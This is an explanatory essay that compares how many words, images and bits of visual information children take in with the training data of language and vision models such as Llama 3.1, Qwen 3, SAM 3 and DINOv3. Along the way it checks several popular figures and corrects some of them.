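In 2021, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues replaced ImageNet's categories with a new list in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*. Their dataset, ecoset, has more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 basic-level categories. They started with the nouns that occur most often in 51 million words of American film and television subtitles, and kept those that people rate as concrete. The categories include "man", "woman" and "child", none of which is a category in the ImageNet challenge set.

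To test whether a more human list produces a network that responds to pictures more as people do, they trained two kinds of network on ecoset and on the challenge set, ten copies of each with different random starting values. They then showed the networks pictures that people had looked at in a brain scanner. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how much a network's responses differed and how much activity in the brain's higher visual areas differed. By this measure, a network resembles the brain if the pairs it responds to similarly are also the pairs the brain responds to similarly.

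The ecoset networks matched brain activity better. Their final layers accounted for up to 17 percentage points more of the explainable variation in one set of brain scans, from five people, and up to 12 points more in another, from fifteen. They also agreed better with people's judgements of which objects are alike. The advantage remained when the researchers trimmed both datasets to the same number of categories and photographs, so the choice of categories seems to be responsible. Mehrer and colleagues describe the improvement as modest.

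The gain was greatest for pictures of people and animals, although only 19% of ecoset's photographs show living creatures, compared with 39% of the challenge set's. More pictures of animals evidently don't help much if the network has to use them to learn to distinguish breeds of terrier. But ecoset comes no closer to the number of labelled pictures a child sees, because it has about 2,700 photographs per category, twice the maximum in the challenge set.

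THINGS, which Martin Hebart and colleagues released in 2019, covers more kinds of object with far fewer pictures. It has about 26,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds, or around 14 for each. That is too few to train a large network from scratch, and its makers intended it mainly for experiments in which people and models see the same objects.

### Systems without a fixed list

A network built for the ImageNet challenge can only choose among 1,000 categories. Many current systems have no such list. These open-vocabulary systems look for whatever the user describes in a word or phrase. This became practical after researchers trained networks on pictures and their accompanying text, so that a phrase and a matching picture produce similar sets of numbers inside the network. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes a rapid series of such systems since 2023. One of them, OWLv2, made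 its own training examples by marking objects in captioned pictures from the web.

Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, finds and outlines every instance of a concept in a picture or short video. The user specifies the concept with a short noun phrase, an example marked with a box, or both. According to Meta's *Segment Anything Model 3*, earlier systems could handle common concepts such as "person" but had difficulty with ones like "the striped red umbrella".

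Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, explain how it handles a phrase. One part of the network looks at the whole picture and estimates the probability that the thing is there at all. Other parts each propose an object and estimate the probability that it matches, assuming that the thing is present. The system multiplies the two:

score of a proposed object = *P*(phrase is present) × *P*(object matches | phrase is present)

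If the picture almost certainly contains no umbrella, every proposed umbrella gets a low score, even one that looks a lot like an umbrella up close.

The high-quality part of SAM 3's training data has 4 million different noun phrases and 52 million outlined objects in 5.2 million images. At first, people checked all the outlines. The researchers then used those checks to train AI systems to do the same job, which roughly doubled the speed and left people to correct the hardest cases. To find rarer concepts, the researchers used a catalogue of 22.4 million entries based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They also included many phrases for things that were not in the image but were easily confused with something that was. In a smaller test run, adding 30 of these phrases per image raised the system's score for judging whether something was present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

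Four million noun phrases is about a hundred times the 42,000 lemmas that an American 20-year-old knows, but a noun phrase is a different unit from a lemma. "Red apple" and "green apple" are two phrases. A child who knows 300 nouns and 20 words for colours and patterns can form 6,000 such phrases from 320 words, though some describe nothing the child will ever see. The average of 13 outlined objects per phrase also does not mean that SAM 3 can learn a new concept from 13 examples, because the examples for "red apple" also help with "apple", and the average leaves out the network's pretraining.

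Performance on a wide range of phrases is a more useful measure of coverage. Carion and colleagues built a test with 207,000 phrases, and had three people annotate each example in one part of it to see how well humans do. The main score combines two abilities:

score = 100 × (accuracy of the outlines) × (accuracy in judging whether the thing is present)

SAM 3 scored 54.1 on this part, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. Its score rose to 62.3 when AI checkers were added to review its answers. People fall well short of 100 partly because the phrases can be ambiguous. A "mouse" may be an animal or a computer accessory, and annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a "mirror" includes its frame.

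By April 2026 a system could do well on this test without being built for it. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a general image generator that beat the other systems not trained on SAM 3's data. A Gemini language model first decided for it whether the requested object was in the picture.

The length of a category list is no longer a useful measure of what a vision system can recognise. With SAM 3, the user chooses the list, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out, and each additional concept requires another search of the picture. Checking one photograph for every category in ImageNet would take 21,841 searches.

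SAM 3 accepts any phrase but does not handle every phrase equally well. Carion and colleagues tested it on a collection of specialised datasets with labels outside its normal range. It scored 15.2 out of 100 for finding the right objects when given only their names, and 36.5 after training on ten examples of each.

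## How much language does a child hear, compared with a language model's training text?

A child hears between about 100,000 and 1 million words a month, counting repeats, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023). That is 6 million to 60 million words by the age of five. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 11 trillion words, which is 190,000 times the child's higher total and 1.9 million times the lower one. The child's total is less certain than the model's because nobody has recorded everything a child hears for five years.

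### Counting the words around a child

The traditional method is to visit a family, record for an hour and transcribe the tape. Betty Hart and Todd Risley did this once a month for two and a half years with 42 families in the American Midwest, and published their results in 1995. A careful transcriber can tell who is speaking and to whom. But an hour a month is less than 0.3% of a toddler's waking time, and some families talk differently when a researcher is in the room.

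The choice of which hours to record can distort the count even when no visitor is present. BabyView is a collection of videos from cameras that young children wear on their heads at home. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trains models on these videos and assumes 697 utterances an hour. It warns that this may be an upper limit, because parents are likely to record at times of day when there is more talk.

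Day-long recorders reduce both problems. The child wears a small audio recorder for 8 to 16 hours during the family's normal day. Transcribing all of that by hand would take too long, so software finds adult speech near the child and estimates the number of words from the sound, without identifying them. The best-known system is LENA. Independent assessments have criticized many of the studies testing its accuracy for lacking thorough outside review.

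Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children hear about 13,000 words a day. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses that figure to calculate a total of 19 million words in the first four years, or about 400,000 a month, which is near the middle of Frank's range.

The densest recordings so far come from 15 American homes. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) put cameras and microphones in the main living areas and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Software then searched the recordings for minutes in which the infant was present and somebody was speaking, and transcribed those minutes. For the eight children analysed in *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), the transcripts contain between 6 million and 27 million words per child.

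Even these counts are imperfect, because the cameras covered only the home and switched off after dinner, and the transcripts contain many errors. In a sample that people also transcribed, the software caught 59% of the words they wrote down, and 74% of its words matched theirs. Two people transcribing the same minutes agreed with each other about as poorly, probably because so much household speech is faint or half audible. The software's word totals were more reliable than its individual words, and had a correlation of 0.84 with the human totals.

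### From a few days to several years

To get from a sample to a total, researchers multiply a rate by the time the child spends awake:

*W* = *r* × *h* × 365 × *y*

Here *W* is the total number of running words, *r* is the number of words per waking hour, *h* is the number of waking hours a day and *y* is the child's age in years.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses hand-made transcripts of 42 children from two earlier studies to estimate how many words children hear. Adults spoke an average of 1,537 words an hour to these children. At 12 waking hours a day, this comes to about 561,000 words a month, or 34 million by age five. A child one standard deviation above average hears 1.71 times as many words, and a child one standard deviation below hears the average divided by 1.71. About two-thirds of children would therefore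 have heard between 20 million and 58 million words by age five.

The formula uses the same rate at every age. Frank checked this assumption in four other sets of recordings and found no significant change between 8 and 36 months. The total for age five extends that rate two years beyond the ages he checked.

Some studies report utterances or hours of speech rather than words. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, compares four of them by allowing 400 milliseconds per word. At that rate, an hour of unbroken speech contains 9,000 words, so the 1,537 words in Frank's average hour would take about ten minutes to say.

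Counting a child's waking hours precisely, rather than assuming 12 a day, makes little difference. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) uses data on children's sleep to calculate a total of 20,645 waking hours by age five, 6% fewer than 12 hours a day would give.

The estimate depends more on which of those hours researchers count, and at what rate. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues measured the rate only during 20-minute stretches of continuous speech, which gave a median of about 3,500 words an hour across the eight homes. They assumed a child hears speech at the household's rate for two hours a day in the early months, rising to eight hours by 14 months. By this method, one child, whom they call Coral, hears roughly 10 million words a year, close to Frank's upper bound of 12 million.

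Estimates of how many words a child takes in by age 18 can differ severalfold, depending on the assumed words per hour and hours per day. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) works through two cases. A child who attends to 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day takes in 142 million words in 18 years, while one who attends to 600 words an hour for eight hours a day takes in 32 million. Both rates fall within the range that earlier studies report.

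Frank's 2023 bounds include both cases. At 12 waking hours a day, they correspond to about 270 and 2,700 words an hour, and by age 20 they add up to roughly 30 million and 200 million words. A person who reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, takes in more than 10 million extra words a year, so Frank puts the upper bound for a literate 20-year-old at about 400 million. These limits are rough, and Frank calls the upper one "soft". Researchers who simulate infant learning face the same uncertainty. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026), a review of such simulations, cites a 2024 paper by Coffey and colleagues on why it is important, and hard, to bound how much speech infants hear.

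A few days of recording may give a decent estimate of how much language a child hears in a year but a poor one of how often the child hears a particular word, such as "tractor". Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues compared word frequencies in eight of the homes in their study and in CHILDES, a large archive of transcribed conversations with children. On average, about 52% of the words in each collection had a similar frequency (within a factor of two) in no more than three of the other homes. Random samples of days from a single home also came to resemble that home's full record only slowly as more days were added.

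### Speech to the child and speech around the child

Estimates of how much speech a child hears depend on whether they include everything said within earshot or only speech addressed to the child. Dupoux assumed that 62% to 64% of what infants hear is addressed to them. On that assumption, a child who hears 1,000 words of directed speech an hour hears about 1,600 words in all. But *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (2024) found that children in every group studied heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them, which would make the total more than double the directed speech.

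The share of adult speech addressed to the child also rises with age. *What do North American babies hear?* (Bergelson and colleagues, 2019) found this in 10,861 hand-labelled adult utterances from day-long recordings of children aged 3 to 20 months in 61 homes. The cross-linguistic study suggests that the share rises because the amount of speech addressed to children stays about the same while the amount of adult conversation around them falls.

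The dispute over the "30 million word gap" is also partly about what counts as input. Hart and Risley found that children heard 2,153 words an hour in professional families, 1,251 in working-class families and 616 in families on welfare. They projected these rates over four years to get totals of 45 million, 26 million and 13 million words, a difference of about 30 million between the richest and poorest groups. This result led to many American programmes that encourage poor parents to talk more to their children.

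The projection requires a child to listen for more than 14 hours a day from birth. The same hourly rates give a gap of 20 million words if infants are awake for nine hours a day, as Dupoux assumed. Sperry, Sperry and Miller repeated the study in 2018, also with 42 children, and did not find the original gap. Families varied more within each social class than between classes, and the difference between middle-class and poor families shrank when the researchers counted all the speech the child could hear. A replication with more families found a gap of about 4 million words.

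Larger collections of recordings have not entirely settled the question. In the 61 homes, children of more educated mothers heard more speech addressed to them. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) later analysed more than 40,000 hours of audio from 1,001 children on six continents and found no evidence that children of more educated mothers talk more, according to Neuroscience News' *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*. The two results are compatible because the second is about how much children say, not how much they hear.

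The dispute matters much less for the comparison with language models than for education policy. Children in Hart and Risley's richest group heard 3.5 times as many words as those in the poorest. Even the poorest group's 616 words an hour comes to about 225,000 words a month at 12 waking hours a day, more than twice Frank's lower bound.

People in some communities speak relatively little to young children. Researchers found similarly low rates among Tseltal Maya families in Mexico and on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, although the two societies treat small children very differently. Studies of rural communities also find that an important part of the speech a child hears comes from siblings, cousins and other children. Software that counts only adult words would miss this speech. Children in these places still learn their language, so a child can learn from less speech than American adults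 address to an average child.

### The size of a training set

Some developers of openly released models publish how many tokens they use for pretraining. Meta reports about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, and Alibaba reports about 36 trillion for Qwen 3 (2025). The models in Frank's 2023 comparison were trained on far fewer tokens, with 500 billion for GPT-3 and a trillion for Chinchilla. Developers of the leading closed models do not disclose their totals, and for one commercial model Frank had only a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion.

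A common rule of thumb for English is 0.75 words per token. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are then 11.25 trillion words, and the ratios to a five-year-old's total are:

11.25 trillion ÷ 60 million = 187,500

11.25 trillion ÷ 6 million = 1,875,000

The rule of thumb is approximate, particularly because training sets also include computer code and text in many languages. It can be inaccurate even for English. The 24 million words of conversation with children that Frank prepared for the 2026 study came to about 47 million tokens, or roughly half a word per token. At that rate, both ratios would be a third smaller.

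The table repeats the calculation for three models and four learners, using 0.75 words per token. The last three columns show how many times more words the model received than the person.

| Learner | Words received | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower bound | 6 million | 62,500 | 1.9 million | 4.5 million |
| Five-year-old, upper bound | 60 million | 6,250 | 190,000 | 450,000 |
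| 20-year-old, lower bound, without reading | 30 million | 12,500 | 375,000 | 900,000 |
| 20-year-old, upper bound, with reading | 400 million | 940 | 28,000 | 68,000 |

The data gap therefore ranges from less than a thousandfold to more than four millionfold, depending on the person and the model. For any one person, the gap is 72 times larger with Qwen 3 than with GPT-3. In 2023, Frank described the gap as up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults. For a five-year-old at the lower bound, it is now more than six orders of magnitude, entirely because developers use more text.

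Counting overheard speech changes the ratio by much less. At Frank's average rate of child-directed speech, a five-year-old has heard 34 million words, and Llama 3.1 was trained on about 330,000 times as many. If the child has also overheard an equal amount of adult conversation, the total doubles to 67 million, slightly above Frank's upper bound, and the ratio falls to about 170,000.

### Testing two popular figures

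A person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to *Brains over Bots* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. The release doesn't show how the institute reached that number. It announced *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a theory of how children build up a language. The paper's argument doesn't depend on the 92,000-year figure.

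This most likely means that a child would take 92,000 years to hear as many words as the model received in training. At Frank's bounds of 1.2 million and 12 million words a year, a child would hear between 110 billion and 1.1 trillion words in that time. GPT-3's training text, at about 375 billion words, is within this range. A child would take 92,000 years to hear that many words at about 11,000 words a day, slightly below Gilkerson and colleagues' figure of 13,000.

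The figure is therefore plausible for a model from 2020 but far too low for newer ones. The same child would need about 2.8 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3.1 was trained on.

Patel's figure of "close to a million fold", in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compares a model with an adult who has taken in 200 million words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years. Nobody listens for that long, but 200 million words is reasonable for someone who also reads, since it is half of Frank's upper bound for a literate 20-year-old. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That may be true of spoken and written words, but Patel doesn't count signs, which are also language.

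The estimate for the models is less certain. Patel treats each word a person takes in as one token. At 0.75 words per token, 200 million words are about 267 million tokens, so Llama 3.1 received 56 thousand times as much text as this adult, and Qwen 3 135 thousand times as much. A millionfold gap would require a training set of 267 trillion tokens, more than seven times the size of Qwen 3's. That is within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions for the leading models, but their developers have not published figures to confirm it. With the published figures for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, a millionfold gap is possible for a five-year-old who hears little speech, but not for Patel's adult.

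## How much does a child see, compared with an image dataset?

By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, according to slides from a talk by LeCun (2024). If we count 30 images a second, a common frame rate for video, the child has seen 1.7 billion images, about 120 times the 14 million in ImageNet. If we count one image every five seconds, the total is 11.5 million, somewhat fewer than in ImageNet.

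Thirty frames a second is a convention for cameras and screens. The slower rate comes from *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took one frame every five seconds from videos recorded by cameras on infants' heads and had people identify the objects in each frame.

A child's visual experience can be compared with a video dataset in hours, without choosing a frame rate. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. But most image datasets consist of still photographs, so comparing them with a child's experience requires dividing that experience into pictures.

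### Counting fixations

Human eyes move in quick jumps and stay nearly still in between. People take in most visual information during these pauses, which are called fixations. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, used them to estimate how many pictures a person has seen:

number of fixations = waking seconds × fixations per second

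One estimate for a five-year-old is based on 99.4 million waking seconds and an average fixation of 390 milliseconds, or 2.56 fixations a second, which gives 254 million fixations. Li reached a similar total for a three-year-old because she assumed about twice as many eye movements per second.

Fixation length and waking time are both uncertain. A fixation can last from a tenth of a second to two seconds, depending on the person's age and the task. The 390 milliseconds comes from children inspecting pictures, and the figure for adults is extrapolated from the trend in the children's data. The estimated waking time of 27,600 hours is about a third more than the 20,645 hours that sleep data give for a five-year-old, so the total may be too high.

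Many consecutive fixations show nearly the same scene, so Huber and colleagues also calculated totals that count only some of them. The table shows these totals in millions of pictures.

| Average age | Every fixation | Every third fixation (about one a second) | Every 24th fixation (about one every eight seconds) | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 254 | 85 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 405 | 135 | 16.9 | 2.6 |
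| 11 | 571 | 190 | 23.8 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 779 | 259 | 32.4 | 4.5 |
| 28 | 2,024 | 675 | 84.3 | 9.9 |

The last column differs from the original. In a 2022 preprint of the study, Huber and colleagues list 4.24 million pictures for a five-year-old at one a minute, but that is the number of fixations divided by 60. One picture per waking minute is the number of waking seconds divided by 60, or 1.7 million.

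They consider the two middle columns the most reasonable. By those estimates, a five-year-old has seen between 10.6 million and 85 million pictures, which is 8 to 66 times the 1.28 million training photographs in the ImageNet challenge set.

### Children and networks on the same photographs

Huber and colleagues wanted these counts in order to explain why networks trained on the ImageNet challenge set recognise clear photographs about as well as people do, but do much worse than people on noisy or warped ones. Networks trained on far larger datasets handle distortion well. If people also handle it well because of how much they have seen, young children should be noticeably worse at it than adults.

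The researchers tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, from 17 schools in Bern, and nine adults. Each person saw a photograph for 300 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise that prevented an after-image, and then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a knife, a clock or a dog. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

One group of children saw photographs in which 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels had turned black or white. The researchers told them that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the photographs. A second group saw photographs with increasingly smeared shapes, which had supposedly been left out in the rain. Both groups also saw undistorted black-and-white photographs.

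The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, were less accurate than adults even on the undistorted photographs. They recognised only 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on cars and airplanes. To separate the effect of distortion from these gaps in knowledge, Huber and colleagues divided one score by the other:

relative accuracy = accuracy on distorted photographs ÷ accuracy on undistorted photographs

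By this measure, the youngest children were almost as good as adults. Accuracy itself rose most between the 4-to-6 and 7-to-9 age groups, and the ability to cope with distortion changed little after age nine. The researchers concluded that older children know more categories but do not recognise objects in a fundamentally different way.

They then gave the same photographs to five networks, two trained on the ImageNet challenge set and three on larger collections. A network normally goes through its training set several times, so the table gives both the number of different photographs and the total shown during training, including repeats. The last column comes from a separate test of whether the network recognises things by shape or by texture.

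| Network | Different photographs | Total shown | Choices based on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million | 8% |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million | 26% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | 57% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | 56% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 35% or 45% |

(The preprint lists 45% shape and 65% texture for SWAG. The two should add up to 100%, so one of them must be wrong.)

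On the more heavily distorted photographs, the 4-to-6-year-olds beat both networks trained on the challenge set, which were 15% to 30% less robust. Those networks had been shown 95 million and 115 million pictures. A five-year-old has seen 85 million images if we count about one per second, or 254 million if we count every fixation. The children therefore did better with a roughly similar amount of input.

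SWAG and the 13-to-15-year-olds both got roughly 65% of these photographs right. But SWAG processed 7.2 billion pictures during training, which is nine times the teenagers' 779 million fixations, or 28 times their total if we count one picture a second.

The comparison is closer for BiT-M if only different photographs count. BiT-M coped with distortion about as well as a six- or seven-year-old, and its 14 million photographs are close to the number of pictures a child of that age has seen, counting one every eight seconds. But BiT-M was shown each photograph thirty times, so its total is far higher than the child's. Whether it matches a child's efficiency therefore depends on whether those repeats count as one example or thirty. Training usually crops or recolours a photograph a little differently each time, so the repeats aren't identical, but they are probably less varied than thirty real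 views of a dog.

The choice of photographs favoured people. To avoid frustrating the children, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, but they didn't screen photographs this way for the networks. The adult scores for each type of picture come from only three people.

The argument from age is weaker than the direct comparison with networks. A 14-year-old has made three times as many fixations as a five-year-old but copes with distortion only slightly better, which suggests that more experience doesn't help much. But extra data can also stop helping a network. SWSL trained on 67 times as many different photographs as BiT-M and was about equally robust. Children may have learned to handle distortion from experience and reached a plateau before age four, by which time they had already seen millions of pictures. Huber and colleagues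 acknowledge that four-year-olds are already quite old for studying how an ability develops.

### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

A third group of children and adults saw pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Either answer counted as correct, because the aim was to see which feature people relied on. The youngest children chose the shape 88% of the time and the adults 97%. None of the five networks classified the pictures by shape more than 57% of the time.

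Huber and colleagues also checked whether children, adults and networks made mistakes on the same photographs. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the photographs by chance. The researchers corrected for this with a standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two observers agree beyond what chance would produce. If chance predicted agreement on 68% of the photographs and they agreed on 84%, kappa would be 0.5. For distorted photographs, it averaged 0.36 between people of different ages but only 0.13 between people and networks. Children and adults tended to find the same photographs hard, while the networks often failed on different ones. A network can therefore match a child's score without recognising things in the same way.

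Later networks have matched or exceeded children's preference for shape. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that ViT-22B, a network trained on about 4 billion pictures, chose the shape 87% of the time, almost exactly as often as the 4-to-6-year-olds. The same year, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos found that Imagen, an image generator they adapted to classify pictures, chose the shape 99% of the time. Both networks trained on more pictures than the number of fixations a five-year-old has made, so these results show that networks can learn to rely on shape, but not that they can do it with a child's amount of data.

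### Image datasets in 2025 and 2026

Image datasets have continued to grow. Meta's DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network released in 2025, learned without labels from about 1.7 billion pictures, which its developers selected from some 17 billion public Instagram images. The selected set is about 7 times as large as the number of images a five-year-old has seen if every fixation counts, or 160 times as large if only one picture every eight seconds counts. It is slightly smaller than the 2 billion fixations of a 28-year-old.

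Collections that pair pictures with text from the web are larger still. LAION-5B, an open collection released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion pairs. In 2025, Google researchers reported training models on 100 billion pairs. That is about 390 pictures for every fixation a five-year-old has made, and about 50 for every fixation a 28-year-old has made.

The gap in pictures is still much smaller than the gap in words. If a child sees one picture every eight seconds, even the 100-billion-picture collection has fewer than 10,000 times as many pictures as a five-year-old has seen. Llama 3.1 trained on at least 190,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

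### A few objects, seen many times

Unlike web photographs, which mostly show different objects, a child's views are mostly of the same ones. Ramirez and colleagues describe a case from the psychologist Carolyn Mervis, whose one-year-old son learned the category "duck" largely from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. He may have had thousands of views of only a handful of ducks.

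Ramirez and colleagues analysed 87 mealtimes recorded by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They looked for eight kinds of object, including cups, spoons, chairs and tables, in 11,549 frames. On average, 48% of an infant's views of one kind of object, such as cups, were of the same object, and 78% were of the three most common ones.

The most common table made up 75% of the views of tables, while the most common chair made up 29% of the views of chairs, presumably because homes have more chairs than tables. Mealtimes may exaggerate the repetition, since infants usually eat in the same few places from the same few dishes. But they eat about five times a day, so meals are a substantial part of what they see.

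One-year-olds recognise an unfamiliar cup as readily as their own, even though what they have seen appears to have little variety. In machine learning, larger and more varied training sets generally help a network recognise new objects, so such repetition would seem to be a handicap.

Ramirez and colleagues propose that the repetition helps. An infant sees the same cup from above, from the side, half hidden by a hand and in different light, so even views of one object vary a great deal. The researchers compared the colours in every pair of pictures from the same category and linked the most similar tenth of the pairs. The result was "lumpy": clusters of very similar pictures, mostly of the familiar object, with links to pictures of other objects. They suggest that these links help an infant connect the familiar cup with new ones and find what cups have in common. (Comparing the colours of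 whole pictures is a crude test, because two different cups on the same tablecloth can count as similar.)

They then tested whether a network benefits from the same structure. They made small training sets of about 600 pictures per category from computer models of airplanes, beds, bottles, cars, chairs and cameras. In the infant-like sets, many of the pictures showed different views of one object, and fewer showed the others. The uniform sets spread the pictures evenly over the objects. They made three versions of each kind of set, trained a network eight times on each version, and tested all the networks on 3,600 pictures of objects that hadn't appeared in training.

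The networks trained on the infant-like sets recognised the new objects better in all three versions. The total number of pictures was the same, so the difference came from how they were distributed. This is direct evidence that repetition can be useful when a training set is small. The networks learned from labelled pictures of clean computer models in only six categories, so the result doesn't show how much of an infant's ability depends on repetition. It also doesn't show that a dataset of billions of photographs would improve if its developers replaced most of the pictures of different cups with pictures of one cup.

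### How many bytes reach a child's brain?

LeCun's calculation avoids choosing a picture rate by counting bytes. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres in total. In 2024, LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. The 16,000 waking hours are 57.6 million seconds, so by age four the total is:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 petabytes

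A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, or 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. LeCun compared the child's total of about 1.15 petabytes with 10 trillion tokens of text at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes, which gives the child 58 times as much data as the language model. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens take up 30 terabytes, which lowers the ratio to 38.

The assumption of 10 bytes a second for each fibre is much too high, judging by measurements from animals. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the electrical pulses of the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times. A pattern of pulses that recurs whenever the same scene appears tells the brain something about the scene, while differences between repeats are noise. The researchers therefore calculated:

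information rate = total entropy rate − noise entropy rate

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a signal is. Seven types of cell in the guinea pig retina sent, on average, between 6 and 13 bits a second each. Koch and colleagues estimated that the retina's 100,000 or so cells together send about 875,000 bits a second. At the same rate, the million cells of a human retina would send roughly 10 million bits a second, the speed of an early Ethernet connection.

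Each fibre therefore carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes, which reduces LeCun's total by a factor of eight. The retinas in this experiment had been removed from the animal, but *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a similar rate in awake mice, with a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell.

A second correction is needed because both eyes see much of the same scene. An essay on the online forum LessWrong counts two eyes as providing 1.2 times as much information as one, instead of twice as much. That factor is an assumption, but some reduction is clearly right. With both corrections, the total by age four is:

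1.2 million × 10 bits a second × 57.6 million seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 86 terabytes

This total is about a thirteenth of LeCun's original figure and 2.9 times the 30 terabytes of text. The true total is probably lower, because neighbouring cells send partly overlapping signals and Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent.

LeCun has also revised the calculation. Slides from LeCun (2026) use 1 byte a second per fibre, which gives about 115 terabytes for the child, compared with 90 terabytes for 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each. LeCun still concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, but the ratio has fallen from 58 to 1.3. With a lead this small, the result depends on the model chosen. Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens take up 108 terabytes at 3 bytes each, which is less than LeCun's new total for the child but more than 86 terabytes.

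These comparisons match everything a child sees with only the text a model reads. In a reply to the LessWrong essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that comparing sighted people with the leading models should include the models' visual training data. If an average compressed photograph is 100 kilobytes, DINOv3's 1.7 billion pictures come to about 170 terabytes, twice the corrected total for a four-year-old. At the same size, 100 billion pictures come to 10 petabytes, more than a hundred times the child's total.

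### Redundancy

A file can be far larger than the information it contains, because much of its data may be redundant. Data are redundant to the extent that you can predict them from the rest of the file. Most of a photo of a white wall is redundant, for example, because each patch looks like the patch next to it.

Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, but a streaming service can compress it to about 5 million and still send a good copy, because most of each frame resembles the frame before. At that rate, a video of everything a child saw while awake until age four would take up 36 terabytes, not much more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

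Text is redundant too. The LessWrong essay estimates that a token stored in 16 bits contains only about 4 bits of information, since a reader can often guess what comes next. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens contain 7.5 terabytes of information, and the child's 86 terabytes are about 11 times as much. But that ratio overstates the difference, because the retinal measurements account only for redundancy between moments very close together. A child's kitchen looks much the same every morning, and the 86 terabytes include that view again each time.

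In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed and may hold more knowledge per byte than vision. LeCun replied that the physical world is much richer than anything people can express in language, and that most human knowledge comes from interacting with it. That may be true, but a count of bytes can't establish it, for a reason LeCun gave later in the interview. A program trained to predict video can't predict the texture of a carpet that the camera hasn't reached yet. Such details take many bits to record, yet a child could ignore nearly all of them and still learn what a carpet is.

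The brain appears to discard most of what reaches the eye. *The restless brain* estimates that roughly 10 billion bits a second arrive at the retina, 1 million leave it and 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes. Koch and colleagues' estimate of what leaves the retina is ten times as high, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

People's senses take in far more information than their actions convey. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits a second, averaged over activities such as typing, speaking and solving Rubik's cubes. They estimate that one eye takes in 1.6 billion bits a second by multiplying its 6 million colour-sensitive cells by about 270 bits a second each.

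The table multiplies each of these rates by the same 57.6 million waking seconds. The last column shows the total divided by 30 terabytes, the size of 15 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each.

| Where the information is counted | Bits a second | Total by age four | Ratio to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina | 10 billion | 72 petabytes | 2,400 |
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 11.5 petabytes | 380 |
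| Optic nerves, at 10 bytes a second per fibre | 160 million | 1.15 petabytes | 38 |
| Optic nerves, at 10 bits a second per fibre, with overlap | 12 million | 86 terabytes | 2.9 |
| Leaving the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 7.2 terabytes | 0.24 |
| Reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes | 0.0024 |
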